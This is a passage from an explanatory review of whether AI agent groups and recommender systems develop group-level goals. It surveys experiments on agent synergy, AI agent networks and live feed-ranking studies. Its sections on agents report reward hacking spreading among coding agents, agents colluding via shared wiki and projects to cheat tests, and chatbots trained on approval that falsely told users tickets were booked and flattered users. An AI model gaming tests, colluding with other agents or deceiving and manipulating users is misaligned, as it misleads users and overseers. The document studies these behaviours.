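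Vₜ is the difference between the total and the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. A positive S indicates synergy, but a negative S doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts redundant information several times. Riedl also measured the synergy between two agents' guesses in predicting both agents' next guesses, and how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error.

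Short records can produce high scores by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any stable roles, and shuffling the rounds disrupts the timing between agents. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
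| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Synergy in the group's error (S) | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |

Synergy appeared with every prompt, but only the theory-of-mind prompt made the agents' guesses jointly informative about where the group was heading. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better, probably because they needed both a common aim and different contributions.

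The evidence for synergy is weaker than the small p-values suggest. On the S measure, only about 3.5 per cent of single groups reached significance at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence depends on pooling hundreds of groups. The pairwise measure is also flawed, because two unconnected agents would score above zero if each agent's guesses depended only on its own previous guess.

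The comparisons with shuffled data are supposed to correct for this, but the results depend on the comparison. The main analysis sorts guesses only into high and low. When Riedl used three categories and subtracted what agents mechanically guessing the midpoint would do, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed pairwise synergy. Subtracting a steady trend over time instead left synergy in the plain and persona groups but none in the theory-of-mind groups.

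### Why synergy is not a goal

Two independent fair coin flips have a full bit of synergy about whether they match, although coins have no goals. Riedl likewise calls synergy a structural property that does not imply sophisticated cognition. The plain groups showed synergy even though their guesses were not jointly informative about the next error.

Every agent in Riedl's groups held its group's goal, because each prompt told the agent to help its group reach the mystery number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the experiment in a discussion of "emergent collective agency", which it defines as new collective capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses. The experiment may show such a capability, since dividing up the guesses takes several agents, but it can't show a collective goal that no agent held.

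Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This criterion would work poorly for detecting group-level goals. They point out that redundancy makes a system robust, whereas synergy can disappear when one part fails. If outrage on the invented video platform survived the replacement of any one participant, several participants would have to be able to keep it going. That suggests redundancy, so an auditor who looked only for synergy might miss the goal.

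### A habit that spreads

Agents in a group can also come to behave alike by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance.

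Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

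Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The experiments that changed only the shared record show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, although neighbours might also resemble each other for other reasons.

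Is this a group-level goal or contagion? If cheating were the group's goal, the group should find new ways to it when somebody blocks the old ones. A contagious habit should fade when agents stop meeting examples of it. Vaid's results look like contagion:

- After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit mostly stayed with the agents that had seen the cheat.
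- One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings.
- On the second problem that Vaid used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy. Each agent seems to have been trying to get its own code accepted, and a teammate's cheat supplied both a method and apparent permission. This explanation doesn't need a group goal. However, the agents had few ways to get around an obstacle, so the experiments could not have revealed much persistence even if it existed.

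### Echo chambers in a simulated network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users. GPT-4o-mini played each user from a profile based on a US election survey. The profiles included party, age, religion and interests. Over the simulation's 10,000 steps, users wrote posts about news stories, reposted one another and chose whom to follow.

Users mostly followed members of their own party. The *E–I index* is the number of links between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84, so about 92 per cent of links stayed within a party. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts.

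Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their network had a simple recommender that filled half of each user's feed with popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. When they ordered those posts by time instead, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has equally many followers and approaches 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The partisan clusters remained. Ranking therefore produced much of the concentration of attention, while the echo chambers came from users' choices about whom to follow.

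The clusters also survived when Larooij and Törnberg promoted posts from the opposing party, because users kept engaging with people who agreed with them. The echo chambers are a side effect of many users having similar preferences, though their persistence might look like a system getting around an obstacle. On a real platform, too, if the remaining participants each have their own reasons to produce a pattern, its survival after the ranking algorithm is removed is only weak evidence of a group-level goal.

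The simulation doesn't measure how strong these preferences are in real people. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate partisanship, and Larooij and Törnberg warn of such biases. Two other models produced the same general patterns, but they could share the bias.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and is modelled on the discussion site Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having over two million registered agents and no human users.

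People shape much of what happens on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some give their agents much more freedom than others. Ning Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that anyone with an access key could post in the name of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots, which had inspired headlines about AI consciousness, to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

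Li used the timing of posts to distinguish automated from human activity. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that few people would post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But irregular posting doesn't prove that a person is writing, because an agent's timing can also be irregular if it responds to mentions, retries after errors or stops when its owner's laptop shuts down. Even perfect regularity shows only that a program sent the posts, and its owner may still have specified what to argue.

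*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. These measurements are hard to interpret because the agents may have picked up these habits from one another, or their owners may have told them to seek upvotes and fit in. Giving many agents identical files and assigning some of their upvotes at random would help separate the two explanations.

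### Has anyone found a collective agent since 2025?

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents and that such phenomena were hard to identify in theory and in practice. Two episodes from the summer of 2026 come closest to a first case, leaving aside language-model sellers that collude on prices.

Agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to pass one another questions and answers. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent lasted only about an hour. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits of 1,201 usernames and found that newcomers soon came to share the same habits about where to write, what to call themselves and how to phrase their messages.

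De Marzo and colleagues reproduced these habits with simple models of copying. In one, an agent that turns to a new page creates it with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks a page at random from the last 100 edits. The model predicted that 8.4 per cent of pages would attract at least ten usernames, and 9.7 per cent did. The model represents neither goals nor the usefulness of a page, so this is good evidence that order in a group need not come from a common purpose. However, copying explains the form of the agents' messages better than why they helped at all, since an agent that posted its answers was mainly helping others.

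Whether AI agents cooperate may depend on the wording of their prompt, even when nobody asks them to cooperate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents shared storage without knowing it. One model's agents coordinated through this storage in 50 of 50 trials when their prompt included the ordinary instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 without it.

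The second episode is the stronger candidate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation organised joint projects to cheat on their tests, and that some risked failing their own tasks for the "collective". The philosopher Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, stresses that the agents developed conventions, roles and commitments that constrained both them and the agents who arrived later. When a coordinator's run ended, other agents took over its projects. Grinbaum places the result between "corporate agency" and "statistical aggregation", because the group's membership shifted and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

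This is fairly good evidence that advanced AI agents pursued an aim as a group. They tried several approaches to the same end and reached milestones that single agents probably could not have reached. But participants held this aim themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents with impossible tasks already shared the objective of getting a passing score anyway. The agents that made sacrifices for the collective gave its interests as their reason, so they had also adopted its aim, much as trustees adopt the aim of their charity.

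It is also unclear how well the group would have coped with losing particular members. Activity on its largest project fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended, although a lack of useful results contributed to the fall. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI tools to read most of the record, and they found mistakes in the tools' work. To find out whether the agents formed a collective agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to run such a group again in a sealed environment and remove coordinators or change what cheating achieves.

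## Can a recommender and its users drift towards an aim neither chose?

A *recommender*, such as a video platform's ranking algorithm, learns from users' reactions to what it shows them. But watching may also change what users like, which changes the reactions the algorithm learns from next. The algorithm and its users can therefore drift together, away from anything the users asked for or the engineers intended.

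### A loop with two kinds of video

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model the user's half of this loop with a simple rule. The user has some level of interest in each kind of item, which can be positive or negative, and clicks with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−interest))

A user with zero interest therefore clicks half the time. Each click raises the user's interest by a small amount δ, and each ignored recommendation lowers it by δ. The average change is δ*p* − δ(1 − *p*) = δ(2*p* − 1), so interest tends to grow if the user clicks more than half the time and to shrink if the user clicks less than half the time.

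Suppose a user clicks on 55 per cent of angry videos and 45 per cent of calm ones, and δ is 0.01. One recommender always shows the kind the user is more likely to click on, and another picks at random. The table gives the probability of a click, using the average change and ignoring random variation.

| Videos recommended so far | Angry, if the recommender shows the favourite | Angry, if it picks at random | Calm, if it picks at random |
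|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| 200 | 63% | 58% | 42% |
| 400 | 80% | 63% | 37% |
| 600 | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 89% | 11% |

A mild preference becomes overwhelming under both recommenders. The random recommender uses no information about the user, so the direction of the drift must come from the user's initial tastes and how clicking changes them. Ranking only speeds up the drift, and here it doubles the speed because it shows angry videos twice as often.

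With more kinds of item, ranking makes a bigger difference. Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 items, five of which the user saw at each step, and compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. All but the random one soon showed mostly the same five or so items. The user's interests moved fastest under a recommender that picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click, and next fastest under one that knew the user's current interests perfectly. Two standard learning algorithms, which had to discover those interests by trial and error, came next. Adding a little randomness to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the drift, because it found items that the user could grow attached to even faster, but adding much more slowed the drift down. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no item appeared too often.

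The result depends on the rule for how interests change, and nobody can observe interests directly. Jiang and colleagues show that if repetition weakens an interest instead of strengthening it, the interest can settle at a fixed level, an ordinary equilibrium. Their model has only one user, so it leaves out the influence of friends.

Even with the runaway rule, the loop doesn't have a goal. Suppose a news story put our user off angry videos, so that the two click rates swapped. The same loop would then drive the user towards calm videos and never back to angry ones, like the satellite that stays in whatever orbit a nudge gives it. The recommender optimised for the next click, an objective its engineers chose. The extreme taste is a side effect of the pair, since it requires both a user whose tastes respond and a recommender that keeps supplying the same thing.

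### When it pays to change the user

A recommender that maximises clicks over time can gain by changing what a user will click on later, whereas one that maximises only the next click cannot. Suppose a user clicks on calm videos 60 per cent of the time, whatever they have seen before. The same user clicks on angry videos 50 per cent of the time today, but 80 per cent of the time tomorrow if they see one today. Showing calm videos on both days brings an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks, while showing angry ones brings 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. A recommender that maximises the two-day total will therefore show an angry video today, even though the user is less likely to click on it, because seeing it makes them more likely to click on another tomorrow.

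Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an obvious safeguard, rewarding the algorithm only for the present, can fail. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions. It is a problem when an algorithm scores better by changing people than by predicting them, and its designers didn't intend it to. The paper calls the incentive to change people *hidden* as long as the algorithm learns as though the incentive weren't there.

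To see whether it stays hidden, they devised a very small "unit test" in which a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move.

| | It cooperated last time | It defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| It defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns a learner 0.5 more in the current round but lowers its reward by 1 in the next. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, averaging −0.5. One that always cooperates averages 0, but must give up reward now to improve its own future circumstances. The learner passes the test if it defects.

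Simple learners passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, a common technique called *population-based training*:

1. Train many learners side by side, each rewarded only for the current round.
2. At regular intervals, compare their latest rewards.
3. Replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alter every learner's settings, such as how fast it learns.

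With large populations, the learners often failed by cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate had put themselves in a better position, so they scored well when the learners were compared, and the outer loop copied them. This happened even though nobody had changed the reward and no single learner had begun to take the future into account.

A second cause does not require an outer loop. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its records associate cooperation with good rewards. In three of five runs, this misleading correlation led Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to keep cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

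Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. They run several copies of the game and move every learner to a different copy after each round, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learners, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in small populations with a comparison after every round.

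Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which each recommendation increases readers' interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see come back less often. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Only recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate caused this extra change. Context swapping did not work here. Because the influence on readers was built into the simulation, we can't use the experiment to estimate how strong that influence is on real sites. The experiment does show that the choice of training method can increase it.

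A platform can have an outer loop even if nobody calls it one. Suppose the engineers run 20 versions of the ranking algorithm, each trained to predict the next click, and keep the versions with the best monthly figures. They may be selecting for versions that make users easier to predict. The objective is still the engineers' own, and changing users is only a means to it. But it takes the ranking algorithm and the selection procedure together to steer users, much as the actor and critic together maximise a reward that neither maximises alone. This pair acts on the users, who needn't share any aim with it.

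### Estimating the change before it happens

A company could try to find out how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning a model of users from the platform's records:

1. Collect the lists of items that past users saw and the items they chose.
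2. Train a neural network to infer from each user's history what that user's preferences will probably be at the next step. The network never sees preferences. Engineers have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and they train the network until the preferences it infers would produce the choices that users really made.
3. Let the new recommender make a list for a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

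The engineers then need to know which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and treat large departures from them as a warning, without trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change, and another is the "natural" change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations. To measure the departure, they ask how much users would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had followed the safe shift.

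They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They designed the simulation so that some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which gave a far-sighted recommender a reason to shift users toward those preferences. The table covers recommenders that could train directly on the simulated users. Its figures show the total value of the items chosen over one user's history, judged by three sets of preferences.

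| Recommender | By the preferences users ended up forming | By their initial preferences | By their "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the present | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts the future | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts the future, with all three measures in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to form, but users would have found its choices worthless by the preferences they started with. Adding the safe shifts to the objective removed most of this effect but reduced engagement somewhat. A recommender with the same mixed objective did nearly as well when trained only on the learned model of users. That model overestimated the combined score of the recommender that ignored safe shifts, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked it below the recommender with the mixed objective.

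The designers chose the objective here, which was engagement. The far-sighted recommender, rather than the pair, was responsible for the change in users' preferences, since users with the same psychology changed much less when the recommender's objective changed. This way of dividing responsibility is useful and could be applied to a real platform if the model of users were good enough. Carroll and colleagues warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways, and that the assumed rule for how users make choices may be hard to get right.

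The random baseline also has a flaw. In the example with two kinds of video, random recommendations raised the user's click rate on angry videos from 55 to 89 per cent. An investigator who called this change natural would attribute to the ranking algorithm only the change beyond it, even though both recommenders fed the same loop.

### Changes that people want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that no baseline of this kind can separate good changes from bad. People often welcome a change in their tastes, even one that a recommender causes. Someone who starts watching concerts and comes to love opera may be delighted with the change, even though it is far from both of Carroll and colleagues' safe shifts.

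Ashton and Franklin therefore want recommenders to learn *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care how their preferences change. They may accept a change they set out to make but resent the same change if somebody else engineered it. A platform could ask for consent in advance, similar to how film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it.

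Their objection is sound, and it applies to group-level goals as well as to ethics. If users of the invented platform wanted to become angrier about politics, participants would hold that aim, so the rise in outrage would not be a group-level goal. But these users say in surveys that they want less outrage, so for many of them outrage is probably a guilty pleasure, which clicks alone could not have shown.

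Meta-preferences cannot resolve every case, because they can change too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might learn to change what people want to want, and so obtain their consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can enter a similar loop if its developer trains it on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted that encouragement. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, but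 the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It reached the same end by different means, but that end was a good rating, which the developers had set as the goal. The simulated users wanted tickets, so the deception came only from the chatbot and its training. Real users might have noticed sooner that they had no ticket and given the chatbot lower ratings.

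Meta tried a milder version on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of a chatbot's replies would receive a heart, or "Love" reaction, and then rewarded the chatbot for replies that scored well. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. On live traffic, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version with none, but its tone became bubblier and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the reward was too strong, the chatbot began ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta had chosen the objective openly, and the farewells exploited it because people often use hearts to close a conversation warmly.

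The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

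OpenAI optimised a mixture of rewards that included users' approval. Its guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and a user who rates one pleasant answer highly isn't asking for a model that flatters them. Neither chose the outcome, which took both the users' ratings and the training to produce. But it was a side effect of a badly weighted reward, not a group-level goal. A single update produced it within days, so users did not have to change. A group-level goal would also have shown some resistance to correction, and here the earlier behaviour returned when the company restored an earlier version.

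### How much of the flattery comes from users?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training strengthens a small bias. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. In an idealised version of this training, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

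old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the developers optimise. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward for agreeing is higher by 1. At β = 1 it agrees 40 per cent of the time, at β = 2 it is 65 per cent, and at β = 3 it is 83 per cent. If the reward for agreeing were lower by 1, the figure at β = 3 would be about 1 per cent.

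Optimisation therefore amplifies any bias in the reward, in either direction, but doesn't create it, as with the ranking of angry and calm videos. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had suggested something false. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers then made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

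They conjecture that the bias will be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because somebody who holds a false belief may reward a chatbot for agreeing with it. They haven't yet tested this.

Human approval may be a weaker cause than this suggests. An earlier study led by Mrinank Sharma, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In three large collections of human ratings, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement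 with true claims, as a good answer should agree with them.

The two results are compatible because a bias that is weak on average can still be strong on some questions, and Shapira and colleagues looked only at questions with a false suggestion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found large differences between groups of raters. When users made invalid moral claims, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in ratings by visitors to an open website, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to represent diverse values across five countries. It is therefore misleading to say that users in general want flattery, since the result depends on whom the developer asks and how.

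Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy that need no human approval. In one experiment, an AI judge graded a small model's answers by criteria such as supportiveness or social harmony. After training, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. In the other, they placed a short profile of the user just before the question, as a chatbot with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This second experiment involved no training, so the effect came from the model and the information it was given. If a company stopped using thumbs-up data and its chatbot kept flattering people, these other sources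 could be the cause, so the continued flattery would be poor evidence of a goal.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that real users approve of things they may not want. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

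A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the chatbot for exchanges that some users later regretted. It is still unknown whether users would then depend on the chatbot more and, in turn, reward dependence more. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful exchanges became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the models had changed, people had come to trust them more, or different people were giving the ratings.

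## What have experiments on live platforms found?

Records of what people watched cannot show whether the algorithm influenced the users or the reverse. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by experimenting on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). To find out whether such a platform has a goal, we need to know whether the algorithm, the users or their interaction caused an outcome. We also need to know whether anything compensated when the experimenters altered one route to that outcome, and whether people and machines had time to adapt.

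### What ranking adds to users' choices

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 US Twitter users to judge tweets from two versions of their own feed. For one version, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person by predicting likes, replies and other engagement. The other version was the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

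The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the newest-first feed vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expresses | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisan leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
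| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that this algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users valued the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the roughly 20 tweets shown to each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users seem to object more to attacks on their own side than to hostility in general, so some may have wanted hostile tweets about the other side. However, the pool was small and the algorithm had chosen half of it,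 so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

Within this snapshot, the outcome changed with the algorithm. Over a longer period, the algorithm's effect is harder to separate from users' choices. Milli and colleagues point out that people discover accounts through the algorithm and then follow them, and that users may learn to write posts it ranks highly. The newest-first feed may therefore already reflect part of the algorithm's effect, in which case the comparison understates that effect.

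### Taking the algorithm away

A different approach is to remove the algorithm and see what changes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram in cooperation with their owner, Meta. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed.

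Guess and colleagues found that those users spent much less time on the platforms. The users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change, and neither did their *affective polarization* (hostility towards the opposing party).

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the comparison group's feed was unusual. They are objecting to some readers' conclusion that ranking algorithms have little to do with political division. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, many of them after the election, to make untrustworthy news less visible. In a separate set of Facebook data, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent around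 that time.

Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is 100, the algorithmic share is 59. Undoing a 24 per cent fall raises it to 59/0.76 = 78, which would cut the gap to about 22 per cent. This correction is rough because the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment, which makes it too large, and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the changes' effect, which would make it too small.

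Bagchi and colleagues are right that the experiment can't show how Facebook's ordinary algorithm treats misinformation. Their objection is weaker against the result on attitudes. The ordinary feed might have polarised people more, but the objection provides no evidence that it would have.

A newer study from the same Meta project had a similar result. Removing sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods did not measurably shift anyone's beliefs, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. Most users had seldom seen such sources, so there was little to remove. The commentary also warns that platforms may use the finding to exonerate themselves.

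### Switching it on and switching it off

The null result on Facebook and Instagram came from switching an algorithm off for people who had long been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching X's algorithm off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. X did not take part in the study.

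| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched algorithm on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

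Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had almost no effect. The group that started with the algorithm on was three times the size of the other, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference. Neither change influenced affective polarization or party loyalty.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative political activists, and some users began to follow them. Posts from those accounts then appeared in the users' chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 60 per cent higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. If so, the outcome came from an interaction in which the algorithm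 showed users an account, they chose to follow it, and it stayed on their list of followed accounts.

People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics and got the same results, but concede that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

X's algorithm made conservative posts 19.9 per cent more likely to appear than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts 3.1 per cent more likely. This conservative tilt may not reflect a hidden aim of X's owner, Elon Musk, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. The posts the algorithm promoted also attracted several times as many likes and comments. The tilt could therefore come from a preference for engaging posts, from somebody's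 political preference or from both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching feeds changes many things at once, so *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hostile content separately, using a browser extension that reordered X's feed before the user saw it. A language model marked political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

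The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 US participants. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts down in one group's feeds and added them to another group's feeds for seven days. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
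| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
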